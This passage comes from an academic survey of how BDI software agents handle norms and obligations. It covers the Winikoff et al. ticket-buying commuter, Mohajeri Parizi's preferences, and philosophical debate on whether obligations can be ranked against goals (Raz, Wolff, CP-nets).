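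Mohajeri Parizi acknowledges that many of these preferences cannot easily be verified before run time. According to the thesis, he has proved his method correct for basic CP-nets but relies on examples for preferences with activation conditions. He responds that agents in changing environments are hard to verify anyway, and that developers could in principle use tools that check an agent while it runs. This is less reassuring for obligations than for meals, because a market operator who wanted to guarantee that the buyer never withholds a debt above 20 would have to examine every combination of beliefs that could activate a statement about money.

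The notation also allows random conditions, which are easy to misread. Mohajeri Parizi gives the example of an agent that prefers the restaurant where it already is "with 80% probability". In the other 20% of cases, this preference is inactive, and if no other preference applies, the agent takes the first available plan. If that plan is also to stay, the agent stays every time.

### Whether anyone has implemented the proposal

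Mohajeriparizi and colleagues published working code for preferences over abstract goals, and Mohajeri Parizi made it part of his agent platform. They mention agents with norms only as a possible use. His 2024 thesis again lists ranking obligations against goals as future work.

The thesis's closest example of a preference between goals and obligations is the simulated drone, which has both a normative advisor and stated preferences. Its two preferences are that attacking a better target is better, and that a target with a greater military advantage is a better target. Neither mentions the law, and Mohajeri Parizi regards this as an advantage because a designer can change the legal rules separately. The preferences make a difference only in district D, where two attacks pass the legal tests and the drone chooses the one with a military advantage of 0.6 over the one with 0.5. The drone never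 ranks an obligation against a goal, because the legal tests resolve every conflict between them before the ranking begins.

Replacing the legal filter with a preference would change the drone's behaviour, even if the drone preferred any lawful attack to any unlawful one, regardless of military advantage. In district B, where no attack is lawful, the preference would rank all six options equally, so the drone would still attack and would choose the option with the greatest military advantage, firing a heavy missile at a data centre, with ten expected civilian deaths. To prevent this, the designer would have to include not attacking among the options and rank it above every unlawful attack.

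## Norms as goals with a plan to comply and a plan to violate

Most architectures for agents with norms prevent any action that would violate a norm, according to *An Agent-Centric Perspective on Norm Enforcement and Sanctions*. In *Engineering norm aware BDI agents*, Winikoff, Dignum, Rodriguez and Thangarajah (2026) instead turn each norm into a goal and give the agent one plan for complying and another for violating. Stated preferences determine which plan the agent uses. This approach is close to what Mohajeri Parizi left as future work.

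Alechina and colleagues called an agent "norm-aware" if it deliberates on its goals, norms and sanctions before selecting a plan. They found such agents hard to program in conventional BDI languages, so they extended one. Winikoff and colleagues instead used existing languages, mainly Jason, and wrote everything the agent needs as ordinary plans, beliefs and rules.

They want the agent to be able to add steps to a plan to comply with a norm, violate a norm knowingly, and choose a different plan because a norm makes the original one less attractive. Their example is a commuter who can walk to work if it is close enough, use a ride-sharing service, drive if they have a car, or take public transport. Passengers on public transport must have a ticket or pay a fine.

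### Writing a norm as a goal

The designer first writes the norm in ADICO form, a format that the political scientists Crawford and Ostrom introduced in *A Grammar of Institutions* (1995). Each letter stands for one part of the norm:

- A, the attributes of those it binds: a passenger of public transport
- D, the deontic: must
- I, the aim: have a valid ticket
- C, the condition: when riding public transport
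- O, the "or else": pay a fine

Crawford and Ostrom would call this a rule, because a norm in their sense has no "or else", meaning no sanction for violating it. The difference matters here because the method uses the sanction to work out how much an agent loses by a violation. The sanction is usually another norm, such as a duty to pay the fine, which can have its own sanction, and the sequence ends with a punishment that somebody can impose by force.

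The designer then turns the norm into a goal-plan tree, with the norm as the goal and three plans below it. The norm's deontic type, such as obligation or prohibition, determines the pattern of the tree.

| Plan | If the norm has "must" | If the norm has "must not" |
|---|---|---|
| Violate | Do nothing | Perform the forbidden action |
| Conform | Perform the required action, or adopt the required condition as a goal | Do nothing |
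| Norm does not apply | Do nothing | Perform the action |

The plans to comply and to violate both have the norm's attributes as their context condition, and a third plan has the negation of those attributes. In the ticket example, a paying passenger can buy a ticket or travel without one, and an agent that is not a paying passenger carries on. Winikoff and colleagues leave out norms with "may" because these do not constrain behaviour.

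A designer who follows this method therefore writes a plan to violate each norm. Mohajeri Parizi's published buyer could not refuse to pay because nobody had written it a plan like REFUSE.

### Linking the norm to the agent's plans

Next, the designer decides where the agent should consider the norm. For a "must" norm, this is while the agent can still take the extra steps needed to comply. If passengers can buy tickets online, the agent can consider the norm as soon as it chooses public transport. If only the station sells them, the designer places the norm later in the plan.

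In Jason, one line of code links the norm to the agent's journey. When the agent is about to go to the station, it suspends the goal of going to work, adopts the norm as a goal, and resumes its journey once it has dealt with the norm. On other platforms, a programmer can insert the norm's goal as a step before going to the station.

For a forbidden action, the designer replaces every occurrence of the action in the agent's plans with the norm's goal. Winikoff and colleagues give the example of a norm against telephone calls on public transport. Replacing every call can restrict the agent too much, because the norm's plans test only whether the agent has the attributes, not whether the condition holds. If the designer also replaced a call that the agent makes from its office, the agent would consider a penalty for something no norm forbids. The designer has to leave such calls alone or make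 the plans also test whether the agent is on the train.

Al and the buyer receive an obligation as an event whenever it comes into force. But the commuter considers its norm only when one of its own plans reaches the link, so it would never consider an obligation that its designer had not linked to any plan.

### Valuings and the choice of a plan

The designer now attaches valuings to the plans. A valuing is a property of an option that matters to the choice, such as its speed or cost. This use of valuings comes from *No Pizza for You* (Cranefield, Winikoff and colleagues, 2017), which describes an assistant that orders meals for an elderly person. Plans have numerical effects on values such as health and wealth, and an external solver looks for the course of action with the best weighted sum. For example, eating a frozen meal adds 10 to health, while eating toast subtracts 10.

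Winikoff and colleagues do not require a single total. The commuter's options have these valuings, with the costs used in the Jason program:

| Option | Speed | Sustainable | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walk | Slow | Yes | 0 |
| Ride-share | Fast | No | 3 |
| Drive | Fast | No | 2 |
| Public transport with a ticket | Medium | Yes | 1, which supports the public good |
| Public transport without a ticket | Medium | Yes | 1.5 for the expected fine, and a loss of reputation |

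The agent estimates the expected fine from the size of the fine and the chance of getting one. Winikoff and colleagues say only that the agent combines the two "in some way", because people tend not to multiply outcomes by probabilities.

The costs of the ticket and the fine belong to the plans for the norm, not to the plan for using public transport, so the designer passes them up the link. Otherwise, public transport would appear free when the agent chose how to travel, and the agent would learn what the norm cost only after choosing.

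The agent also has preferences between valuings, written pref(*v*<sub>1</sub>, *v*<sub>2</sub>) when it prefers the first to the second. No valuing may be preferred to itself, directly or through a chain of preferences. A plan *p* is then among the best for a goal if the agent prefers no other applicable plan for the same goal:

best(*p*) ≡ ¬∃*p*′ : pref(val(*p*′), val(*p*))

Here val(*p*) is the valuing of *p*. These preferences, like the preference statements in a CP-net, may leave two options unranked, so a goal can have several best plans.

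To make Jason choose one of the plans, the designer adds the test "this plan is best" to each plan's context condition. This leaves the decision cycle unchanged, whereas Mohajeri Parizi's method adds a step to it. If he is right that an unchanged cycle preserves autonomy, a designer can declare preferences and still preserve the agent's autonomy.

The method can also be used outside Jason. In plain AgentSpeak, a programmer can write the whole test inside each context condition. JACK already lets programmers write a plan that selects among other plans, and SARL can assign numerical values to context conditions and select the plan with the highest value.

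### When the agent buys a ticket

The commuter prefers a faster option to a slower one. If it values sustainability, it counts a sustainable option as one step faster, which ranks public transport level with driving. If two options are equally fast, it prefers the cheaper one after multiplying any spending on the public good by a weight *w*. An agent that likes to support public services has a weight below 1, so it treats a ticket as cheaper than its actual price.

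Suppose the agent values sustainability, has no car, and works too far away to walk. Public transport now counts as fast as ride-sharing and costs less, so the agent uses it. It then prefers buying a ticket to travelling without one if

*w* × 1 < 1.5, that is, if *w* < 1.5

Winikoff and colleagues report that the agent buys the ticket at a weight of 0.5 and knowingly violates the norm at a weight of 2. The ticket counts as 0.5 in the first case, which is less than the expected fine, and as 2 in the second, which is more. In general, the agent switches at a weight equal to the expected fine divided by the price of the ticket.

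If the agent has a car, it compares the cost of driving with both ways of using public transport. It prefers to drive only if driving costs less than either of them:

*d* < min(*w* × 1, 1.5)

where *d* is the cost of driving. The table applies these two conditions to four weights.

| Weight on public-good spending | Cost of the ticket to the agent | Expected fine | What the agent does on public transport | It prefers to drive if driving costs less than |
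|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 | Buys a ticket | 0.5 |
| 1 | 1 | 1.5 | Buys a ticket | 1 |
| 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | Violates the norm, because that plan comes first | 1.5 |
| 2 | 2 | 1.5 | Violates the norm | 1.5 |

At the switching point, the agent prefers neither plan, so both count as best and the order of plans still decides between compliance and violation. Jason runs the first plan, which in the published program is the plan to violate.

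Driving normally costs 2, so the agent never drives, whatever the weight, because it can always travel without a ticket at an expected cost of 1.5. To show a norm changing the choice of transport, Winikoff and colleagues had to lower the cost of driving. Suppose it costs 0.8. An agent with no norm about tickets sees public transport as free and takes it. An agent with the norm and a weight of 1 drives, since 0.8 is less than 1. With a weight of 0.5, it would take public transport and buy a ticket. The agent that drives neither complies with the norm nor violates it, because it never needs a ticket.

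An agent that does not value sustainability never makes this comparison. It puts speed first, so it drives if it has a car and uses ride-sharing if it doesn't, regardless of what tickets and fines cost.

### What public spirit and reputation contribute

With these numbers, the agent complies even without public spirit. At a weight of 1, it counts the ticket at full price but still buys one because the fine would cost more. It violates the norm only if it counts public spending as at least one and a half times its price.

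Public spirit makes a difference when enforcement is weaker. If the expected fine falls to 0.8, an agent with a weight of 1 stops buying tickets, but one with a weight of 0.5 continues. If nobody checks tickets, the expected fine is 0 and both travel without one, because any positive weight leaves the ticket's perceived price above 0. Like López y López's pressured agent, the commuter attaches no value to the obligation itself.

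Loss of reputation might have prevented this, but both of the printed preference rules compare only speed and cost. An agent with a weight of 2 therefore violates the norm however much its reputation would suffer. Winikoff and colleagues do include loss of reputation among the valuings of travelling without a ticket, and they introduce valuings partly because people care about things other than money, such as the embarrassment of getting caught.

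A designer could correct this by expressing the loss of reputation as a cost *r* and adding it to the fine. The agent would then comply if *w* < 1.5 + *r*, so at a weight of 2, it would buy a ticket for any *r* above 0.5. But the method was meant to make it unnecessary to reduce reputation to a number. Alternatively, the designer could add another preference rule, for example that when two options are equally fast, the agent prefers one without loss of reputation to one with it. If that rule came before the comparison of costs, the agent would buy a ticket at every weight, as long as both plans were applicable.

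### What the demonstration covers

Winikoff and colleagues evaluate their method only on this example, reporting the agent's choice in six situations where the workplace is too far away to walk to. Without a concern for sustainability, the agent drives if it has a car and uses ride-sharing if it does not. With that concern, it uses public transport without needing a ticket if it is not a paying passenger, buys a ticket at a weight of 0.5, and travels without one at a weight of 2. It drives when they lower the cost of driving and set the weight to 1. The results show that one program can do all three things they wanted, but the example was built for that purpose.

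They also make four modifications to show that a designer can change the norms without rewriting the rest of the program:

- To exempt children under five, and people of 65 or over outside peak hours, they change the rule that defines a paying passenger.
- To add concession tickets, which require proof of entitlement, they add a tree for a second norm, extend the link, and exclude concession travellers from the first norm.
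- To allow for different ways of selling tickets, they move the link to the point where the agent can buy one.
- To add working from home, they put a new goal above the existing tree, with norms that limit home working to three days a week and favour attending certain meetings in person.

The changes are local, as Winikoff and colleagues claim. The second change also shows that applying the pattern does not reveal every way to break a norm. A concession traveller can travel without a ticket or buy the cheap ticket without carrying the card, so the designer has to notice that the tree needs two plans for violation. Winikoff and colleagues also mention another way to comply that their tree leaves out, buying a full-price ticket.

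The fourth modification is meant to show how the agent copes with failure. The agent would rather go to the office than break a norm about home working. If the journey fails and makes the agent late for a meeting, being on time matters more, so it works from home and violates the norm. It can do this because the failure changes a belief that its preferences depend on.

Other failures may not change any such belief. Suppose the commuter has no car, does not care about sustainability, and finds no ride-share driver. If the agent tries the goal again, ride-sharing is still the best plan, because the printed test does not check which plans have already failed. Public transport remains inapplicable, although it would get the agent to work. For this reason, Padgham and Singh criticised programmers for putting preferences into context conditions. The programmer can avoid the problem by making ride-sharing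 depend on a belief that a driver is available and updating that belief after the failure.

Winikoff and colleagues compare their approach with seven earlier ones on four features: whether an agent can add steps, violate norms intentionally and consider norms when selecting plans, and whether the approach works on existing BDI platforms. Only theirs has all four. The comparison leaves out normative advisors, although a buyer that consults one can add steps and violate norms through its ordinary plans. The evaluation includes no users, measurements or direct test against another method.

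### Prohibited conditions and new norms

The method has difficulty with norms that forbid a condition instead of an action, such as being on a train without a ticket. To comply, the agent must foresee which of its plans would bring about the condition, and ordinary BDI platforms do not look ahead. Winikoff and colleagues suggest forbidding the action that leads to the condition, such as boarding without a ticket. They concede that the two norms are not equivalent, because a passenger whose ticket expires during the journey breaks the original norm but not the replacement.

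The agent also cannot take on a new norm while it runs, because somebody has to add the plans for it. The designer finds the links by hand too. A program could find them if it were given a description of every action's effects, but Winikoff and colleagues doubt that the benefit would justify the work of writing those descriptions.

In *Anticipatory Thinking in Normative Contexts*, Hübner, Yan and colleagues describe a Jason agent that can handle both prohibited conditions and norms it discovers at run time. Before it commits to a goal, the agent runs a copy of itself in a simulated environment to check whether its usual plans would violate a norm. If so, it searches for a different sequence of choices among the plans it already has.

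An example agent crosses a grid that contains a restricted traffic zone. The agent's plans do not mention norms. In one test, a norm forbids being inside the zone after the tenth step, so the agent takes a shortcut through the zone until then and finishes its journey outside. In another, the norm applies only at the beginning, so the agent waits for six steps and then goes straight through.

But this agent never chooses to violate a norm. If it finds no compliant alternative, it drops the goal. Hübner and colleagues intend to add deliberate violation later. Their agent needs an accurate model of its environment, and nothing else may change that environment. Checking its usual plans takes time proportional to the length of the journey, but searching for alternatives can take exponential time. Combining the two methods could let an agent compare a foreseen violation with what it would have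 to give up to avoid it, but the agent would have the same requirements.

The amount of computation the 2026 method needs is unknown, and Winikoff and colleagues say that measuring it would require a larger system. It should be small for a single choice. If a goal has *n* applicable plans with one valuing each, testing all of them takes at most *n*(*n* − 1) comparisons, or 12 for the four ways of getting to work. It is unclear how much an agent would slow down with hundreds of plans, many norms, and costs that pass through several links.

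### What the agent controls and what the designer fixes

The commuter has some norm autonomy over compliance. It has a plan to buy a ticket and a plan to travel without one, and a change in the ticket price, the expected fine or its own values can alter its decision. Unlike the coin-flipping buyer, it has a reason when it travels without a ticket, and it could give that reason. In *Evaluating a Mechanism for Explaining BDI Agent Behaviour*, Winikoff and Sidorenko found that survey participants were particularly likely to prefer explanations that include valuings.

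The designer, rather than the agent, selects the norms, writes their plans and decides where to link them. The designer also supplies the valuings and the preference rules, including the rule that speed comes before cost. Because of this rule, an agent that does not value sustainability pays 3 for a ride-share to avoid a slower journey that would cost 1.

The Jason program stores valuings as beliefs, so an agent could change them as it gains experience. After many journeys without meeting an inspector, for example, it could lower its estimate of the fine from 1.5 to 0.9. An agent with a weight of 1 would then stop buying tickets. The published program has no plan for revising the estimate, but a programmer could add one without changing the preference rules.

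The weight on public spending could vary as well. In the model of Cranefield and colleagues, the current importance of a value *v* for a goal *g* is

CI(*v*) = sal(*v*, *g*) × *f*(*T*(*v*) − *S*(*v*))

Here sal(*v*, *g*) is how relevant the value is to the goal, *T*(*v*) is the target level for the value, *S*(*v*) is its present level, and *f* converts the gap between the two levels into a degree of importance. The present level falls over time if the agent does nothing to support the value. A commuter built this way could become more willing to buy a ticket the longer it went without supporting public services. Its designer would still choose the target, which Cranefield and colleagues keep constant for the life of the agent.

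## Whether an obligation can be ranked against a goal

The commuter compares the price of a ticket with a fine, and the buyer compares a debt with a concert. Both programs rely on the assumption that an agent can rank an obligation and a goal on a single scale. Logicians have formalized this assumption. The philosopher Joseph Raz gave a reason to doubt it: an obligation affects how an agent may use its other reasons.

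### Obligations as orderings of possible worlds

Prohairetic Deontic Logic, or PDL, takes its name from the Greek word for choice and defines obligations through preferences. It orders possible worlds, which are complete descriptions of how things might be, from better to worse. Van der Torre and Tan (1997), in *Prohairetic Deontic Logic and Qualitative Decision Theory*, count "*p* should be the case if *q* is", written O(*p* | *q*), as true if

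- no world with *q* but without *p* ranks above a world with both, and
- *p* holds in the best worlds with *q*.

Dignum and colleagues used this logic in their 2000 paper about Al, with a separate ordering for each source of demands. Al's obligations to Bob order the worlds by the punishment for failing Bob, a society's norms by social benefit, and Al's own goals by personal utility. Because these orderings rank the same worlds, Al can merge them into one. Agents that merge them differently have different "personalities". For instance, a legalistic agent ranks every obligation above its norms, and an indolent one wants to make as little effort as possible, even when its obligations are quite strong.

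This is the best formal case for comparing obligations with goals, but it makes obligations depend on punishment. If nobody punishes a breach, all worlds rank equally in the punishment ordering, so the best worlds include some in which Al fails Bob, and Al has no obligation. This fits the paper's definition of an obligation as something that carries a punishment, but many promises carry none.

The other consequence concerns two duties to the same person. Suppose the buyer must pay the seller, with a penalty of 10 for failing, and must return a catalogue, with a penalty of 1. Paying but keeping the catalogue incurs a penalty of 1, while returning the catalogue without paying incurs a penalty of 10. A world in which the buyer keeps the catalogue therefore ranks above one in which the buyer returns it, so by the definition the buyer has no duty to return it. Van der Torre and Tan call this kind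 of clash the strong preference problem. Their logic can avoid it by leaving the two worlds unranked, but numerical penalties make every pair of worlds comparable. Treating obligations as preferences therefore works better if the ranking doesn't have to compare every pair.

### Whose preference an obligation expresses

In *Preferences, Paths, Power, Goals and Norms*, Oren, van Riemsdijk and Vasconcelos also represent goals and obligations as preferences, in their case over the paths that events might take. They argue that an obligation expresses the preference of its creditor, the party who wants it fulfilled, while the agent that has the obligation may have no interest in fulfilling it. A rational creditor prefers paths with fewer violations, and a rational agent prefers paths on which it achieves a goal more often, provided the goal arises equally often on the paths being compared. Without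 this proviso, an agent that wanted to keep its fingers unbroken would have reason to seek out people who might break them, because it could then achieve the goal more often.

In one example, a student wants to keep a library book until week 3 without paying a fine, but the library requires the book back by week 2. The student's preferences form a cycle, because the extra week makes returning the book late and paying better than returning it on time, while the fine makes it worse. Ranking these preferences breaks the cycle, and here the student cares most about avoiding the fine. If nobody has to impose fines, the system has two equilibria, one in which the student returns the book on time and one in which the student does not. If the library obliges a finance agent to fine late borrowers, only the equilibrium in which the student returns the book on time remains.

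The student compares two of their own goals, keeping the book and avoiding the fine, and never ranks the library's obligation against a goal. Oren and colleagues mention that somebody might instead fulfil an obligation to a friend out of concern for the friend's feelings, but leave this to future work.

### Complying because the fine is dearer

An agent that pays only because the fine would cost more has given its obligation a monetary value, but it may not have accepted the obligation. Dignum and colleagues allow for this. They suggest that a decent society has a norm that people should fulfil their obligations. An agent can recognise that it has an obligation, reject that norm, and still comply because the penalty for violation is too high.

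Wolff (1970), in *The Conflict Between Authority and Autonomy*, similarly distinguishes power from authority. Someone who hands over a wallet at gunpoint submits to power. Someone who pays taxes normally recognises a right to collect them. Even a tax evader recognises that right in a way, since no one would speak of "cheating" a thief.

A ranking can represent this difference if it includes both the obligation and the sanction. Suppose one buyer pays only to avoid a ban from the market, and another ranks paying its debts above going to concerts whether or not there is a ban. Both pay while the market bans defaulters. If it stops, the first buys a concert ticket instead and the second still pays. A policymaker who simulated weaker enforcement using only buyers of the first kind would predict more defaults than a mixed population would produce. N-2APL takes an obligation's priority from its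 sanction and gives the programmer no separate place to record whether an agent accepts the obligation.

Raz denied that an obligation is just one more thing to trade. A designer could represent the second buyer's acceptance of its debt as another negative value, by entering how bad the buyer might feel about defaulting as 4. But a concert worth 5 would then outweigh that feeling, and the buyer would be treating its debt as something to trade.

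### Reasons that an obligation excludes

Heuer (2023), in *The Point of Exclusionary Reasons*, explains and defends Raz's proposal that many obligations combine an ordinary reason to do something with an exclusionary reason, which is a reason not to act for certain other reasons. Obligations cannot simply be stronger than other reasons, because some promises are trivial and some ordinary reasons are weighty. Nor are they conclusive, since an elderly relative's urgent need for help can defeat a promise to meet a friend for lunch.

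In one of Heuer's examples, Ann has promised to help Ben move house and then gets a chance to see a new documentary. Her wish to see it is still a good reason to go, but it should not be her reason for breaking the promise. The obligation excludes that reason from her decision without making it any weaker. Similarly, if a parent promises to choose a school only by the child's interests, and the best school is distant and expensive, the fees are still a real cost even though the parent was right to ignore them when choosing.

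An example with invented numbers shows how exclusion differs from weight. Suppose the promise to Ben has a weight of 5 and the film a weight of 3. A relative also wants Ann's help, and Ann would have time for both the relative and the film if she broke the promise.

| Weight of the relative's need | Adding up all the reasons | Ranking the film last | Excluding the film |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Ann breaks the promise, since 4 + 3 > 5 | She keeps it, since 5 > 4 | She keeps it, since 5 > 4 |
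| 5 | She breaks it | She breaks it, because the film settles the tie | She may do either, but not because of the film |
| 6 | She breaks it | She breaks it | She breaks it |

Ranking the film last creates a lexical order, in which a lower consideration matters only if the higher ones are tied. This produces the same choice as excluding the film, except in a tie. A conditional preference can do the same: if the relative's need is below 5, keeping the promise is better than breaking it, regardless of the film. A designer can remove the difference in ties by leaving the film out of the comparison.

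Such a program should leave out only reasons for breaking the promise. Heuer points out that somebody who keeps a promise because it is fun has done nothing wrong. If Ann expects to enjoy Ben's company, the program may count that in favour of helping him.

A ranking of outcomes still cannot express why Ann acts. Suppose the relative's need does defeat the promise, and the relative has a copy of the documentary. Ann might visit to help, or she might visit to see the documentary and help as well. The outcomes are the same, but if she goes for the documentary, she breaks her promise for an excluded reason. A BDI program could record the difference by storing the goal that each intention serves, and its designer could then rank combinations of acts and goals.

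How much this matters depends on whether obligations govern motives. Ezequiel Monti objects to Raz's account with the case of David, who is tired and has promised to go out to dinner. David breaks his promise and stays at home because he wrongly believes it will snow heavily, which is not an excluded reason. Heuer adds the case of a doctor who forgets a necessary test and so acts for no reason. She concludes that people ought also to act on the balance of the reasons that remain after exclusion.

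That requirement concerns acts, so a program can satisfy it with a ranking. Heuer sees that the requirement threatens to make the rule about motives redundant, but she answers that it follows from that rule, because a person who knows which reasons must not guide her can deliberate only with the others. Himma (2024) goes further in *The Practical Otiosity of Exclusionary Reasons*, arguing that exclusionary reasons never have a role in deliberation. *The Curious Case of Exclusionary Reasons* concludes that exclusion is indistinguishable from weight except in a very strong sense. *In defense of exclusionary reasons* (2021) keeps exclusion but bases it on what can justify an act instead of on motives. If any of these three papers is right, a carefully limited ranking leaves out little of what an obligation requires. The ranking can still choose the correct act in almost every case if Raz is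 right, but it then leaves out part of what the obligation requires.

### Pairs that no ranking settles

Some obligations and goals may not be comparable. Dignum and colleagues expect this when demands come from different societies. If Al's co-worker is also a relative, there may be no objective way to compare Al's duty to that relative with his duty to his boss. Each agent then has to rely on a "subjective" preference, which in practice its designer supplies.

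A ranking can leave two outcomes unordered for different reasons. *Modeling Contrary-to-Duty with CP-nets* (2020) uses the example of Cattown, whose mayor has forbidden dogs and expressly allowed cats but has made no rule about bobcats. A garden with a bobcat and one without are strongly incomparable, because no chain of preferences connects them at all. Outcomes are weakly incomparable if preferences connect them but no chain leads from either one up to the other. The buyer's separate preferences for paying its debt and for buying the ticket make those two options weakly incomparable.

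The paper suggests that a designer can repair weak incomparability quite simply, by making one preference depend on another. For the buyer, the designer could say that buying is better than not buying if the buyer pays its debt, and worse if it does not. The four outcomes then form a complete order:

pay and buy ≻ pay only ≻ do neither ≻ buy only

Paying now outranks the ticket, but the designer has also had to say that a buyer who doesn't pay should stay away from the concert. Putting the ticket first in the same way is worse, because the designer would have to rank not paying above paying in some case where everything else is equal, which no longer treats payment as an obligation. The "regardless of" statements of CP-theories avoid both problems if the designer is willing to say which demand comes first.

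If the designer is not willing to rank the obligation against the goal, the agent takes whichever option comes first in the program, as it also does when two options are equally good. Incomparable options differ from equally good ones, however. If the debt and the ticket were exactly equal, adding a free drink at the concert would make the ticket the better option, but if they were incomparable, it might not. *How to model contrary-to-duty with GCP-nets* (Loreggia, Calegari and colleagues, 2022) uses a generalised CP-net that records indifference and incomparability separately, but an agent that takes the first option doesn't use this distinction. The agent could instead ask its owner, though this would somewhat reduce its operational independence. An agent can always act without a complete ranking, but the ranking then doesn't explain what it did.

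### Keep the promise, and if you break it, apologise

Some obligations, which logicians call contrary-to-duty obligations, apply only after somebody has violated another one. Loreggia and colleagues give the examples of apologies and of contracts that require a late supplier to inform the customer or pay compensation. Al's duty to tell Bob that he will not do the task is similar, but it starts when Al decides not to do it.

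Standard deontic logic cannot represent these duties properly, because it counts an act as obligatory only if it happens in every perfect world. In a perfect world, nobody breaks a promise, so nobody has to apologise for breaking one. A ranking does better because it also distinguishes between imperfect worlds. For the promise, three preferences are enough: keeping it is better than breaking it, other things being equal; after breaking it, apologising is better than not apologising; and after keeping it, not apologising is better. Together they give

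keep, no apology ≻ keep, apology ≻ break, apology ≻ break, no apology

Someone who has broken the promise can choose only between the last two outcomes, and the ranking still favours the apology. *Modeling Contrary-to-Duty with CP-nets* states the general result that a consistent CP-net can model a set of obligations of this kind. Comparing two outcomes in a large network can take a lot of computation, but if every feature has two values and the dependencies form a tree, as they do here, the time grows only in proportion to the number of features.

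A BDI agent also needs a trigger to consider the apology. The hypothetical plan REFUSE records the buyer's refusal as a belief, and that new belief could trigger an apology plan.

The test shows a danger in merging this order with the agent's goals. The order always ranks breaking the promise and apologising below keeping it. But if the agent just adds up values, with a penalty of 1 for apologising and a value of 5 for the concert, it will accept the penalty and break the promise. It would follow the rule about apologies perfectly while disregarding the promise.

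### Wolff's dilemma and Raz's answer

If an agent weighs each obligation before complying, it is doubtful whether it accepts anyone's authority. Wolff defines authority as the right to command and be obeyed, where obeying means doing what someone says because they say it. An autonomous person makes the final decision about what to do and treats a command as just one more fact to consider. On a sinking ship, such a person may follow the captain's orders to avoid confusion, but would follow a passenger's orders for the same reason if everyone else did. Someone who accepts commands as final gives up autonomy but is still responsible for their actions. Wolff grants that this can be reasonable, for instance when following a doctor's orders. But he considers autonomy our primary obligation and concludes that no state has legitimate authority.

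Wolff was writing about people who can ask what they morally ought to do, so his argument applies to programs only by analogy. The commuter resembles the autonomous passenger because it considers the ticket rule due to the fine and does not recognise anyone's right to impose it. The buyer whose only plan is to comply resembles someone who accepts commands as final.

In *The Problem of Authority*, Raz asks how anyone could justify subjecting their will to another's. His answer, the service conception, is that an authority is legitimate if people act better on the reasons they already have by following its directives than by judging each case themselves. A patient who wants to recover has good reason to follow a competent doctor. The doctor's instructions then exclude some of the patient's own considerations, but the patient's reasons justify following them.

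Gur (2024), in *The Razian Response to Philosophical Anarchism*, notes that Raz accepts the moral status Wolff gives autonomy and argues that authority is compatible with it. Gur thinks that even if Raz succeeds, the tension remains, because one aspect of a person's autonomy gives way to another. *A Few Words on Authority* is more relaxed, holding that someone who considers breaking a law but decides against it has still shown the utmost respect for its authority.

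A buyer designed on Raz's model would do most of its weighing when it decided whether to adopt the market's norms. Once it had joined, it would no longer weigh its wish for a concert against each debt. It would exercise its norm autonomy mainly in choosing whether to adopt norms, a choice the published buyer doesn't have.

### Whether ranking makes obligations weaker

Ranking obligations against goals may seem to protect an agent's autonomy by turning its obligations into mere preferences. Political philosophy has a similar trade-off. According to *On the Pluralist Critique of Authority*, pluralists hold that one can justify a duty to obey the law, but only by first giving up the idea of authority. The argument about agents that follows does not come from these philosophers.

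An obligation can be outranked without being weak. In Raz's account, for example, an urgent need can outrank an obligation. An obligation is weak if it affects the agent's decision only through its sanction, as in the commuter's program, or if any sufficiently strong wish can defeat it, as in ν-BDI. A designer can avoid both weaknesses by ranking the debt itself and limiting what may outrank it, for example to a medical emergency. The buyer could still knowingly violate its obligation in a realistic situation, so it would keep some norm autonomy.

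The harder case is a buyer that is meant to give in to temptation, as many people do. If it has a single merged ranking, it always does what it ranks highest, so when it buys the ticket instead of paying its debt, it has acted correctly by its only standard. A person can accept a debt, spend the money on a concert and know that this was wrong. A program can represent this only if it keeps the ordering that determines what it ought to do separate from the ordering by which it chooses. The buyer can then choose the ticket while still ranking payment higher in what it ought to do, which gives it a reason to apologise.

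Dignum and colleagues' separate orderings make this possible if the agent keeps them after merging them to reach a decision. In Mohajeri Parizi's design, the advisor already keeps the debt on record, whatever the buyer prefers. If he adds preferences between goals and obligations, they will determine what the buyer does about its debt without changing what it owes under the norms.
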